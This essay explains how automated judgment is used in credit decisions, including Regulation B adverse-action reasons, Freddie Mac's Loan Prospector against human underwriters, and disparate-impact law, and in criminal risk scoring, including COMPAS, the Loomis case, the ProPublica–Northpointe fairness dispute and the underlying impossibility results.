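A lender that turns down a consumer must notify them within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and must give the specific reasons or tell them of their right to ask for them. Under CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, when a lender uses a scorecard to decide, the reasons must be factors that the card actually scored, and the lender may not leave out any principal one. It must disclose "age of automobile" if that led to the denial, even though the connection with creditworthiness may not be clear to the applicant. It need not explain why or in which direction a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough. The commentary discourages giving more than four reasons.

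A lender can find the principal reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with an average. In this invented example, the applicant has 110 points and needs about 145.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average among applicants who just passed | Average among all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 62 | 66 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 35 | 45 | 63 |
| Age of oldest account | 20 | 24 | 27 |
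| Recent applications for credit | 15 | 14 | 16 |

Her largest shortfall relative to people who barely passed is 22 points, on payment history. Relative to all applicants, it is 28 points, on the share of her credit limit in use, with payment history second. The CFPB accepts either method, and both accurately explain the refusal, so the reasons an applicant learns depend partly on a choice of method that she never sees.

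She is still better off than a chess player looking at a tablebase move, because a scorecard has a limited number of factors with known weights. But the letter does not give the number of points she needed, and Regulation B gives her no right to have a person reconsider the decision. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, entitles her to dispute errors in her credit file and to see a credit score that the lender used against her, with the main factors that lowered it. Listing those factors does not by itself meet the lender's duty to give reasons under Regulation B.

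A machine-learning model with hundreds of interacting inputs has no column of points to subtract, so lenders may be tempted to tick the nearest entry on the CFPB's sample form. In a circular on AI and complex credit models, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders may not rely on the sample reasons when these do not accurately describe the real ones. The duty does not depend on the circular, since the commentary already requires reasons that match the factors the lender considered. Lenders can comply only if they can find out what those factors were.

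### Copying the underwriter or fitting the defaults

Mortgage lenders adopted credit scoring late. A house secures the loan, and many lenders doubted that credit card records were much use in predicting whether someone would keep paying for a home. Before 1990, underwriters, the staff who assess applications, checked each one against fixed limits, chiefly on the size of the loan relative to the house's value and on the monthly payment relative to income. Marginal applications required experience, for instance to decide whether a large deposit made up for a high monthly payment.

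In the early 1990s several companies tried to automate this skill by copying it. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, started work on CLUES, the Countrywide Loan Underwriting Expert System, in 1991 and rolled it out in 1993. Its developers derived the rules by watching expert underwriters make decisions. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan (2025), in *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption*, say that the main goal was to process more loans per employee, not to change lending standards. Similarly, early versions of Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter automated the company's manual guidelines. Fannie Mae and its rival Freddie Mac are government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, and lenders across the country follow their guidelines even for loans they do not plan to sell.

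Freddie Mac instead fitted its system, Loan Prospector, to the repayment records of past mortgages. It ran a pilot in 1994 and released the system publicly in 1995.

When developers build a system to copy underwriters, they treat every disagreement with the underwriter as a fault to correct, so the system can improve on the underwriter only by being more consistent. Foote and colleagues quote an industry professional, Makuch, who complained in 1998 that developers had built these systems "without much consideration of whether the manual-underwriting thought process was optimal". The complaint was reasonable because most mortgages never default, so an individual underwriter saw too few failures to learn how much a large deposit offsets a weak credit history, whereas a professional chess player learns the result of every game within hours.

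When modellers pooled the records of many loans, they found that underwriters had been focusing on the wrong things. Freddie Mac's work in the early to mid 1990s showed that borrowers with FICO scores below 620 were more than 18 times as likely to face foreclosure as those above 660. Underwriters had closely watched the monthly payment as a share of income, but it had at best a weak relation to default after allowing for other factors. This makes sense if people mostly default because they lose a job or fall ill while owing more than the house is worth, since a borrower whose income stops cannot pay even a small mortgage for long.

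Freddie Mac put these findings into a one-page form, the Gold Measure Worksheet, which added up "risk units" and set 15 as the most a loan could have. Foote and colleagues work through three imaginary 30-year loans:

| | Loan A | Loan B | Loan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan as share of house value | 90%: 0 | 90%: 0 | 99.5%: +13 |
| FICO score | Over 790: −16 | 640: +17 | Over 790: −16 |
| Debt payments as share of income | Over 50.5%: +30 | Below 32.6%: 0 | 50.5%: +18 |
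| Months of payments in reserve | 2–3: 0 | 2–3: 0 | 5: −6 |
| Interest rate | Fixed: 0 | Fixed: 0 | Adjustable: +6 |
| Total | 14 | 17 | 15 |

Loans A and C pass and loan B fails. An underwriter going by the traditional limits would probably have favoured B, whose payments take up less than a third of the borrower's income. (In these examples the ratio also covers car loans and other regular debts.)

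Loan Prospector applied the same kind of reasoning with a more elaborate formula that Freddie Mac kept secret. For most ordinary loans it returned "accept" or "caution". Freddie Mac would buy an accepted loan without further analysis, while a caution sent the file back to the lender for manual underwriting, where a person could still approve it. Lenders handed over these decisions quickly, partly because the company that wrote the formula also bought the loans, so a lender who followed an "accept" had a buyer. In 2023 lenders used Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's system for around two-thirds of American mortgages.

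Johnson and Tzur-Ilan could separate the effects of the new rules from those of automation because both companies' early systems were automated, but only Freddie Mac's, Loan Prospector, had new rules. Lenders mostly chose the system of whichever company already bought their loans. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan compared early adopters in the same postal areas and estimated that Loan Prospector raised lending at high multiples of income by about 10%, across rich and poor borrowers alike, and pushed up house prices. Faster processing mattered less; automated underwriting cut the average time from application to closing by only about four days.

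### A thousand mortgages judged twice

These results show that the machine's judgements differed from the underwriters' and that lenders acted on them. Freddie Mac also had evidence on which judgements were better. Sometime after 1994 it bought about 1,000 mortgages from a major lender through a programme for affordable housing, and its quality-control staff found that the loans fell outside its guidelines. A team scored 700 of them with the worksheet in a few hours. Human underwriters reviewed all 1,000, which took six months. Both approved about half, but not the same loans.

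Freddie Mac then waited to see how the loans performed. Foote and colleagues, citing a 2000 article by Straka, report that over the first three years the loans the worksheet rejected had almost three times the foreclosure rate of those it approved, and nine times the rate of 30-day late payments. The loans the underwriters rejected did about as well as the ones they approved. Straka wrote that the underwriters' ratings "performed not much better (if better) than flipping coins".

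*Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending* (Gates, Perry and Zorn, 2002) compares underwriters' verdicts on a pool of loans with those of two versions of Loan Prospector. It checks the verdicts against whether each borrower fell 90 days behind. In the table, 1.00 is the delinquency rate of the whole pool.

| Who accepted the loan | 1995 version: share of loans | 1995 version: delinquency | 2000 version: share of loans | 2000 version: delinquency |
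|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine and underwriters | 24.0% | 0.21 | 44.7% | 0.66 |
| Machine only | 20.8% | 0.21 | 42.7% | 0.75 |
| Underwriters only | 27.5% | 1.75 | 6.9% | 3.52 |
| Neither | 27.7% | 1.52 | 5.8% | 2.55 |

The 1995 version accepted 44.8% of the loans, and the underwriters accepted 51.5%. Any difference in the quality of their choices has to come from the loans that only one of them accepted, because the loans both accepted add the same number of delinquencies to each side. The loans that only the underwriters accepted made up 27.5% of the pool and had 1.75 times the average delinquency rate, so they account for about 48% of all delinquencies. The loans that only the machine accepted account for about 4%.

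Part of that gap might come from strictness, since the machine accepted fewer loans and a stricter judge usually has a better record. But strictness cannot explain why the underwriters' verdicts added nothing useful to the 1995 machine's. The loans the machine accepted did equally well whether or not the underwriters agreed. Among the loans it did not accept, those the underwriters liked did slightly worse than those they disliked.

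By 2000 Freddie Mac had enough confidence in the system to relax its cutoff, and the new version accepted 87.4% of the pool. The accepted loans had a relative delinquency rate of 0.70, against 1.04 for the much smaller group that the underwriters had accepted. The 2000 version still accepted about 62% of all the delinquent loans in the pool, compared with about 54% for the underwriters, so Freddie Mac would have taken on slightly more delinquent loans in exchange for many more loans overall.

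The method is simple enough to use elsewhere. Two judges rule on the same cases, neither adopting the other's verdict, and checking the outcomes then settles the cases where they disagree. This needs far fewer assumptions than comparing average accuracy, and it focuses on the cases where the choice of judge changes what happens to someone.

The evidence has weaknesses. Freddie Mac employees wrote the study using company data, and Freddie Mac wanted lenders to adopt Loan Prospector. Straka's comparison used the same loans, so it isn't independent support. The loans were also unusual, since they came from a single lender and a special programme, and Freddie Mac reviewed them because it already had doubts about them. By the time Freddie Mac built the 2000 version, it knew how most of these loans had turned out, so the test of that version is fair only if the modellers left them out of the data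 they used to build it.

### Loans that nobody made

The most serious limit is that all 1,000 loans had been made and sold, so a lender's underwriters had approved them before Freddie Mac's reviewers saw them. Nobody knows how the applicants the lender refused would have repaid, a gap in the evidence called selective labels.

The comparison covers only loans that people had already approved. The 2000 version accepted 87.4% of those loans, which does not show that it could safely accept 87.4% of all applicants. The gap also makes the underwriters look worse than they were. If the lender's own underwriters had already rejected the applications with the faults that underwriters notice, a second group would find few such faults left to catch. The coin-flipping result therefore shows that a second human review of approved loans was nearly worthless, but not that the first review was.

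Freddie Mac's design avoided a worse form of the problem. An ordinary loan file has no outcomes for applicants the underwriter refused, so an analyst can study the loans that only the underwriter accepted but not the ones that only the machine would have accepted. Freddie Mac's reviewers judged loans that had already been made, so analysts could see whether the borrowers the reviewers would have turned away paid or defaulted.

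Scorecards have the same gap. Regulation B's first condition requires comparing creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants, but a lender sees repayment only from applicants it accepted. Analysts can estimate whether rejected applicants would have repaid, or check whether they repaid other lenders. The most reliable method is to accept a random sample of applicants below the cutoff and record whether they repay, which costs money because many of them will default.

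Random assignment can also be used to compare human underwriters with algorithms. In *Rise of the Machines* (2025), Jansen, Nguyen and Shams report an experiment in which a car-loan company randomly sent about 140,000 applications to one or the other, so that both received the same mix of applicants. The algorithm's loans carried higher interest rates, earned 10.2% more profit each and defaulted 6.8% less often. The algorithm's advantage was larger on complex loans and where the underwriters' incentives conflicted most with the company's.

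This experiment is stronger evidence than Freddie Mac's, though it measures the lender's profit rather than repayment. Some of that profit came from charging borrowers more, which a borrower would not count as better judgment. Profit per loan also leaves out the good customers that the machine and the underwriters each refused. But the experiment rules out the possibility that machines beat underwriters only on a hand-picked pool.

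### The fair-lending dispute

Most critics of credit scoring accept that scores predict default, but object that an accurate forecast can perpetuate past injustice. If lenders refused a group's parents and grandparents, its members will tend to have smaller savings and shorter credit records, and more of them will miss payments when they lose a job. A scorecard fitted to defaults will give them lower scores even if it contains no information about race. Scores are also less precise for minority and low-income applicants, largely because their credit files hold less data, as Blattner and Nelson found in *How Costly is Noise?* (2021). This hurts the good borrowers in those groups most, because the score is less able to distinguish them from bad ones.

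Defenders reply that credit scoring should be compared with loan officers, not with an ideal judge. A 1990s study by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston found that lenders turned down black and Hispanic mortgage applicants more often than white applicants with similar finances. A formula at least applies the same weights to everyone. Gates, Perry and Zorn found that Loan Prospector's greater accuracy led to higher approval rates, with the biggest gains among traditionally underserved borrowers.

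That is a good argument against returning to manual underwriting, but it does not show that more accuracy will keep narrowing the gap. In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Fuster and colleagues compared machine-learning models with simpler statistical ones on American mortgages and found that black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain from the newer models.

For decades, American law addressed this disagreement through the "effects test", also known as disparate impact. A lender could be liable for a neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate, unless it could justify the practice by a legitimate business need. A scorecard that met all four of Regulation B's conditions could still contain a factor open to challenge.

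In April 2026 the CFPB abolished the effects test under Regulation B. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) argues mainly from the wording of the Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" certain traits and, in the agency's view, does not refer to the effects of a lender's actions. The agency also worries that lenders who fear liability will take race into account to even out their results and will hesitate to try new methods. Opponents replied that the Act treats intent as one factor in setting punitive damages, which would make little sense if every violation were intentional. They also cited a 1976 Senate report that left courts and agencies free to consider the effects of a lender's practices.

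The two sides disagree about the history. NCLC, a consumer-law centre, describes the rule as a break with 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators. Supporters of the rule pointed out that only one federal appeals court had directly decided the question, and that court relied largely on the same legislative history.

For credit scoring, the practical issue is how to prove intent. The new rule still forbids lenders to use a neutral-looking factor as a stand-in for race in order to favour or disadvantage a group. A fitted model can produce a wide gap between groups even when nobody chose its factors with that aim, which is why several opponents of the rule raised AI credit models. The rule's supporters see no discrimination in such a case. The two sides disagree about whether an unintended gap wrongs anyone, and better repayment data would not resolve that.

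### The law in late 2026

The new version of Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations have asked a federal court in Washington to strike it down (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026). Two of the co-plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, help lenders test their models for bias. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the plaintiffs did not ask for an injunction to suspend the rule during the case, and that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. Lenders can follow the new text until the court rules. Claims about effects are still possible for mortgages, because the Supreme Court allowed them under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, and for other loans under some state laws. The four conditions for a sound system and the duty to give reasons are still in force.

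European law gives refused applicants more grounds for a challenge. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that seriously affect a person and are made by software alone. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, argued that the rule didn't cover its scores because the banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time, and the judges gave that practice more weight than who formally signed the refusal.

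In February 2025 the same court ruled on the case of an Austrian customer whom a mobile phone company had rejected after an automated credit check. It held that such a person can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind the result, and that handing over a formula is not enough. The EU's AI Act also classes the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, although the duties for that class do not yet apply.

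A new Consumer Credit Directive, due to apply from 20 November 2026, will let consumers assessed automatically by a lender have a person explain the assessment, listen to their side and review the decision. A reviewer can correct a plain mistake, such as a stranger's debt in the applicant's file, and can consider facts that the score left out. The results from Freddie Mac's thousand loans give less reason to expect a reviewer to improve on the score by looking at the same facts again.

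## Risk scores in sentencing: one outcome, two tests of fairness

Developers build risk assessment instruments for criminal courts much like credit scorecards, but fit them to new arrests within a set period instead of missed payments. Later arrest records can also be used to check the forecasts. American courts have nonetheless mostly treated the scores as advice. The best-known dispute about them began in 2016, when a news organisation and a software company examined the same arrests and disagreed about whether the scores were fair to black defendants.

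### What goes into a COMPAS score

The tool in that dispute was COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), from Northpointe, a company that now trades as equivant. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* describes a list of 137 questions for people under arrest, including whether their parents ever went to jail and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. Software converts the information into scores from 1 to 10 for general and for violent reoffending. Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. A separate part of the COMPAS report covers needs, such as housing or addiction treatment.

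Most of the 137 items concern those needs and do not affect the risk score, according to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*. The score depends largely on criminal history. The company treats the exact weights as a trade secret.

The score is a rank. A defendant who scores 8 has a higher raw total than about 70% of a comparison group, which does not mean an 80% chance of a new arrest. To find the rearrest rate for people who score 8 in a particular county, someone has to count how many of them the police arrest again there. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* made this kind of count for Broward County, Florida, where 61.2% of men with a high score reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women.

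Probation and parole departments were the first to use such instruments, to plan how closely to supervise people. By 2016, according to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the scores informed decisions at every stage of a criminal case, starting with the amount of bail. Risk is central to bail and parole decisions. At a bail hearing, the judge decides whether to release a defendant who has not been convicted, and the main lawful concerns are whether the defendant will return for trial and whether anyone will get hurt in the meantime. A parole board decides whether to release a prisoner early, after a court has already set the punishment. A sentencing judge sets the punishment itself, and considers deterrence and retribution as well as the chance of another crime.

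### The grid that came before the scores

Judges had already lost much of their discretion over sentences before they began using risk scores. In the 1980s Minnesota, Pennsylvania and the federal government all adopted sentencing guidelines in the form of published grids. The federal grid has 43 rows for the seriousness of the offence and six columns for the defendant's criminal record. At row 20, a person with little or no record faces 33 to 41 months in prison, and a person with the longest record faces 70 to 87 months. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2005 the federal ranges have been advisory, but a judge must still calculate the range and explain a sentence outside it.

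A sentencing grid is also a mechanical judgment, and it goes further than a risk score by recommending the sentence itself. Nobody can validate the grid against outcomes, because a commission chose the numbers as a matter of policy. But the commission published them, so a defence lawyer can look up the cell, argue that the offence belongs in a lower row, and see exactly how many months that would take off the recommended sentence. A defendant with a COMPAS score can correct a wrong answer but can't work out how the correction would change the score.

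Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, notes that statutes in Pennsylvania and Virginia allowed risk instruments in sentencing as long as the sentence stayed within the guidelines. The guidelines set the range, and the score can lead the judge towards one end of it.

### The Loomis case

Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with five offences over a drive-by shooting, saying that he had driven the car. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge's presentence report included COMPAS scores that rated Loomis high risk on all three scales. It also included a warning that the scores were not meant to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether the offender went to prison.

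The prosecutor cited the scores anyway. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his record under supervision and the risk assessment. The sentence was eleven years, six in prison and five under supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the score had denied him due process. Because Northpointe kept its method secret, he could not check whether the court had sentenced him on accurate information. The score also described a group, although he had a right to an individual sentence, and it took his sex into account. His expert witness told the court that judges did not know which population COMPAS compared a defendant with, whether from Wisconsin, New York or California.

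In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments without a dissent. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

On secrecy, the justices replied that Loomis could see the scores and the 21 questions and answers listed with them, such as his twelve previous arrests, and could dispute any that were wrong. That lets a defendant correct errors in the answers, but it doesn't help one whose answers are correct and whose score is too high because the formula gives some fact too much weight. An American lender that refuses a loan based on a scorecard must name the factors that counted most, whereas Loomis never learned which of the 21 answers mattered.

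The justices largely agreed with him about group data. They noted that a young, unemployed person who was first arrested early in life and has a history of failing under supervision will score medium or high for violence even if he has never been violent. The state's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with the instrument in about 10% of cases and encouraged them to override it when they did. The court said judges should use their discretion in the same way.

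The court accepted that an instrument that ignores sex will misclassify both men and women, and the Broward figures support this. Regulation B does not let American lenders use that argument to justify considering sex. Loomis had not brought a constitutional equal protection claim, under which the argument from group averages would have faced a harder test.

The ruling allows judges to consider a score when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, when judging whether someone can live safely under supervision, and when setting the terms of that supervision. The score may not determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the deciding factor on supervision either. The judge has to give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must also carry written warnings:

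1. Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how the score weighs factors.
2. The scores rest on group data and can identify high-risk groups, but not a particular high-risk individual.
3. Some studies have raised the question of whether the scores put a disproportionate share of minority offenders in the high-risk class.
4. The comparison group is a national sample, nobody has yet validated the instrument for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
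5. Northpointe developed COMPAS for the corrections department's decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

A credit scorecard could have lost its legal status over the problem described in the fourth warning. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed the use of COMPAS, which nobody had tested on the state's offenders, but attached a notice. A judge who reads the notice learns that the score may be wrong, but not by how much or in which direction. The research before the court was mixed. A New York study had found 71% accuracy. A 2007 review for California's prison system had found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending there. A 2010 California study had found that the general scale just reached the conventional standard for accuracy, while the violence scale fell short.

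The permitted and forbidden uses are also hard to separate. Suppose two people with similar records commit the same offence, and the judge uses a low score to keep one out of prison but sends the other there. The score then accounts for the difference between their sentences, whatever reasons the judge writes down.

In Loomis's case, the sentencing judge later said he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without COMPAS, and the justices accepted this. The disagreement test therefore can't show who had authority in this case, because the judge's decision and the score pointed the same way. A judge who has seen a score may also be unable to say reliably what he would have done without it.

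Two justices wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that a judge may consider the score but not rely on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the instrument's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She complained that neither side's lawyers could explain to the justices how COMPAS worked, and that the court "needed all the help it could get" but had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe.

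### ProPublica and Northpointe count the same people

ProPublica published its investigation in May 2016, seven weeks before the Loomis ruling. It obtained the COMPAS scores of everyone scored in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, kept the pretrial scores, and matched them with later court and jail records. It counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. In its main error analysis, ProPublica counted defendants as "flagged" if they had a medium or high score, meaning 5 or more.

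| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |

ProPublica first looked at defendants with no new arrest. COMPAS had flagged 805 of the 1,795 black defendants in this group (45%) and 349 of the 1,488 white defendants (23%). The opposite error also favoured white defendants. COMPAS had missed 48% of the white defendants who were arrested again, compared with 28% of the black ones.

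Northpointe replied that this was the wrong comparison, because a judge looking at a flagged defendant needs to know how often such people reoffend. By that measure the two groups were nearly level, with 63% of flagged black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants arrested again. A separate study by Flores and colleagues found that black and white defendants with the same score were about equally likely to be arrested again.

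COMPAS wrongly flagged 805 black defendants. ProPublica divided that number by the number of black defendants with no new arrest, while Northpointe divided it by the number of black defendants who were flagged. Both calculations are correct. A defendant who won't be arrested again has reason to care about the first, because it is his chance of being flagged anyway. A judge has reason to care about the second, because the judge sees the flag but doesn't know whether the defendant will be arrested again.

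The gap remains when the cutoff is raised above 5, which some critics thought was too low. ProPublica found that black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to receive a false high-risk label when only scores of 8 and above counted. Differences in age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge explain part of the gap. Chouldechova found that, among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for those differences.

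### The identity

Arithmetic ties the two findings together, as Chouldechova showed. Four quantities describe how an instrument performs on a group of people:

- p is the base rate, the share of the group with a new arrest.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people with a new arrest.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people with a new arrest whom the instrument did not flag.
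- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people without a new arrest whom the instrument did flag.

For any instrument and any group they satisfy this equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

This is because flagged people who have a new arrest make up p × (1 − FNR) of the whole group, and for each of them there are (1 − PPV)/PPV flagged people without one. Multiplying the two gives the share of the group that is wrongly flagged. Dividing that by 1 − p, the share of the group with no new arrest, gives the false positive rate.

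Northpointe's test requires the same PPV in both groups. Suppose an instrument passes with a PPV of 0.6 and also misses the same proportion of reoffenders in both groups, an FNR of 0.35. Each group has 1,200 people, and the groups differ only in their base rates of reoffending, which are 0.5 and 0.4.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 600 | 480 |
| Flagged, with a new arrest (65% of the row above) | 390 | 312 |
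| Flagged, without a new arrest | 260 | 208 |
| Share of flagged people with a new arrest | 390 of 650, or 60% | 312 of 520, or 60% |
| No new arrest | 600 | 720 |
| False positive rate | 260 of 600, or 43% | 208 of 720, or 29% |

The instrument meets Northpointe's standard for treating the two groups alike, but a person in group A who is not arrested again is 1.5 times as likely to have been flagged as such a person in group B. The ratio between the two false positive rates equals the ratio between the odds of a new arrest, which are 1 in group A and two-thirds in group B. In the Broward data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, a gap too large for COMPAS to pass both tests.

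Risk scores could be made to pass ProPublica's test instead, but both ways of doing so have drawbacks. One is to flag fewer people in group A. Lowering its false positive rate to 29% while keeping the PPV at 60% would mean catching only 260 of its 600 reoffenders, down from 390. Chouldechova calculated that in Broward the instrument would have had to miss about 70% of black reoffenders to lower the false positive rate for black defendants to the white level. The other way is to set different cutoffs for the two groups and let the PPV differ. This would reduce accuracy far less, and she thought it might be the better choice in some cases. But a flag would then indicate a different likelihood of reoffending for black and white defendants, and a court that openly applied a racial cutoff would face a constitutional challenge.

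### Why a better forecast does not end the conflict

A more accurate instrument would narrow the gap. With a PPV of 0.9 and an FNR of 0.1, far better than any instrument courts have, the false positive rates in the example fall to 10% and 6.7%. The gap shrinks from 14 points to about 3, but people in group A still face 1.5 times the risk of a wrong flag. The gap closes only when the base rates are equal or the errors disappear.

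Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general version that does not depend on a cutoff. It uses three conditions. Scores should be calibrated, so that in each group, for example, about 30% of the people with a score of 30% reoffend. People who reoffend should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who do not.

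A short calculation shows why these demands clash. Let x be the average score of people with a new arrest and y the average score of everyone else, the same in both groups. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so:

p × x + (1 − p) × y = p

For the group with a base rate of 0.5, this means that x + y = 1. For the group with a base rate of 0.4, 0.4x + 0.6y = 0.4. Only x = 1 and y = 0 satisfy both equations, so everybody who will reoffend must have a score of 100% and everybody else a score of zero, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if it comes close to perfect prediction or the groups have nearly equal base rates.

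ProPublica found that COMPAS correctly ranks two randomly chosen Broward defendants only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

The theorem also applies to a judge who estimates risk by instinct, whenever the groups differ and the estimates are fallible. But judges do not write down a number for each defendant, so nobody can usually draw up the same table for them. ProPublica could expose the gap in COMPAS partly because COMPAS leaves a record, so its finding is not evidence that judges do better.

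Which test matters more depends on what happens to people who are flagged as high risk. If a flag brings a longer sentence, a false positive means extra punishment for a crime that never happens. Chouldechova calculated the effect when a flag moves a sentence from the bottom of a range to the top. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference between the groups is the width of the range multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With a twelve-month range and the Broward error rates, black defendants who do not reoffend would serve about two and a half months longer on average than white defendants who do not. When she simulated sentences for the Broward defendants using Pennsylvania's ranges, black defendants received longer sentences on average for every class of charge except the most serious, where there were too few people to tell. If a flag instead brings drug treatment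 or help finding work, the people who lose out are those the instrument wrongly rates as low risk.

Broward County used the scores mainly to decide on release before trial, which later accounts sometimes omit. *Algorithmic fairness* says the scores' errors led to more white reoffenders receiving lighter sentences or parole. ProPublica's analysis cannot support this claim because it measured the scores' errors, not sentences or parole decisions.

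### What an arrest record leaves out

Both sides measured reoffending by arrests. Chouldechova points out that police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the FBI's figures for 2015. Some of the defendants with no new arrest had therefore probably committed another crime. (The share of offenders who escape is lower than those figures suggest, because a person who commits ten burglaries gives the police ten chances.)

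If police caught the same share of offenders in every group, using arrests to measure reoffending would make the base rates too low but leave the comparison between groups roughly intact. But suppose that half the people in each of two groups commit another crime, and that police arrest 80% of the offenders in one group and 60% in the other. The records will show base rates of 40% and 30%, and a risk score fitted to them will correctly predict a difference in arrests even though the two groups reoffend at the same rate. Police also sometimes arrest innocent people, which pushes the recorded rates up. A lender records a missed mortgage payment whoever the borrower is, but an arrest requires a police officer to decide to make one. Checking a risk score against arrests therefore depends on police judgments, and better scoring will not reveal whether those judgments were even-handed.

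ProPublica's data also had an avoidable flaw (*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, 2019). A two-year reoffending rate should exclude people scored less than two years earlier. ProPublica applied that rule to people with no new arrest but not to those who had been rearrested, so recent defendants entered the data only if they had reoffended. This raised the overall reoffending rate to 45.1%. The corrected rate is 36.2%.

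The flaw hardly affects ProPublica's error rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome. It matters more for Northpointe's argument. If the error rates are unchanged, the identity with the corrected base rate gives an overall PPV of about 52%, instead of the 61% in ProPublica's table, which would mean that nearly half the people COMPAS flagged had no new arrest within two years.

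### Untrained people against COMPAS

The argument for giving a risk score any weight is that it predicts reoffending better than people can. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, tested this by comparing COMPAS with people who had little or no expertise in criminal justice. They showed each of 400 people recruited online 50 short descriptions of real Broward defendants, giving sex, age, current charge and number of previous adult and juvenile offences. Participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. They were right 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

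Dressel and Farid also found that a simple formula using only age and number of previous convictions predicted almost as well as COMPAS. Equivant objected that they had wrongly described COMPAS as a model with 137 inputs, when most of those items never enter the risk score. The correction makes the result easier to explain but does not weaken it. Justice Abrahamson had cited an earlier study in which a model using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of previous arrests performed as well as COMPAS. If a court can get forecasts about as accurate from such a simple formula, it is hard to see why a defendant should have to accept a secret one.

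The comparison between people and software is less settled. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, several of whom worked in the federal courts' administrative office, published a rejoinder. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) produced more evidence in a later experiment, reported in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. They noted that the original participants had unusually favourable conditions. The participants saw only the most useful facts and learned after every answer whether they had been right. About half of the defendants reoffended, so predicting reoffending half the time came close to the true rate.

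The new study collected 32,250 predictions from 645 people. Under the original conditions it got much the same result, with people 64% accurate and COMPAS 65%. The participants then predicted which defendants would be arrested for violent crime. Only 11% were. COMPAS was 89% accurate and people who received feedback were 83% accurate. People without feedback were only 60% accurate because they kept overestimating the danger, even though the researchers had told them how rare such arrests were. COMPAS did no better than someone would have by predicting that nobody would be arrested for violent crime.

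It is fairer to compare how well humans and algorithms rank offenders by risk. Lin and colleagues used records from another instrument, the LSI-R, in a state where 9% of offenders returned to prison, and gave participants ten more facts about each offender, such as employment and drinking. The extra facts did little to help participants. The half they rated riskiest contained 58% of those who returned to prison, barely better than chance. The LSI-R's riskiest half contained 74%. The researchers' own statistical model, which the extra facts did improve, reached 80%.

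Judges' working conditions are much closer to the second set than the first, since they read long files and seldom learn what became of the people they sentenced. This is a reason to expect instruments to forecast better than judges, though Scientific American reported that researchers on the earlier study disputed the new results. Both experiments used members of the public, and neither put judges and an instrument through a test like the one Freddie Mac ran on its thousand mortgages.

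### Voters, legislatures and the position in 2026

California voted on risk scores, though for bail rather than sentencing. In 2018 the legislature passed a law to abolish cash bail and have courts sort defendants by risk. The bail-bond industry, which the law would have put out of business, gathered enough signatures to force a referendum. In November 2020 about 56% of voters rejected the law, listed on the ballot as Proposition 25. Some civil-rights organisations had also opposed it because they feared that the instruments would reproduce the racial pattern in arrest records. Earlier that year the Pretrial Justice Institute, which had long promoted risk scores as the alternative to cash bail, had stopped supporting them. Voters could have rejected Proposition 25 because they supported cash bail or because they distrusted algorithms, so the result is weak evidence of either view.

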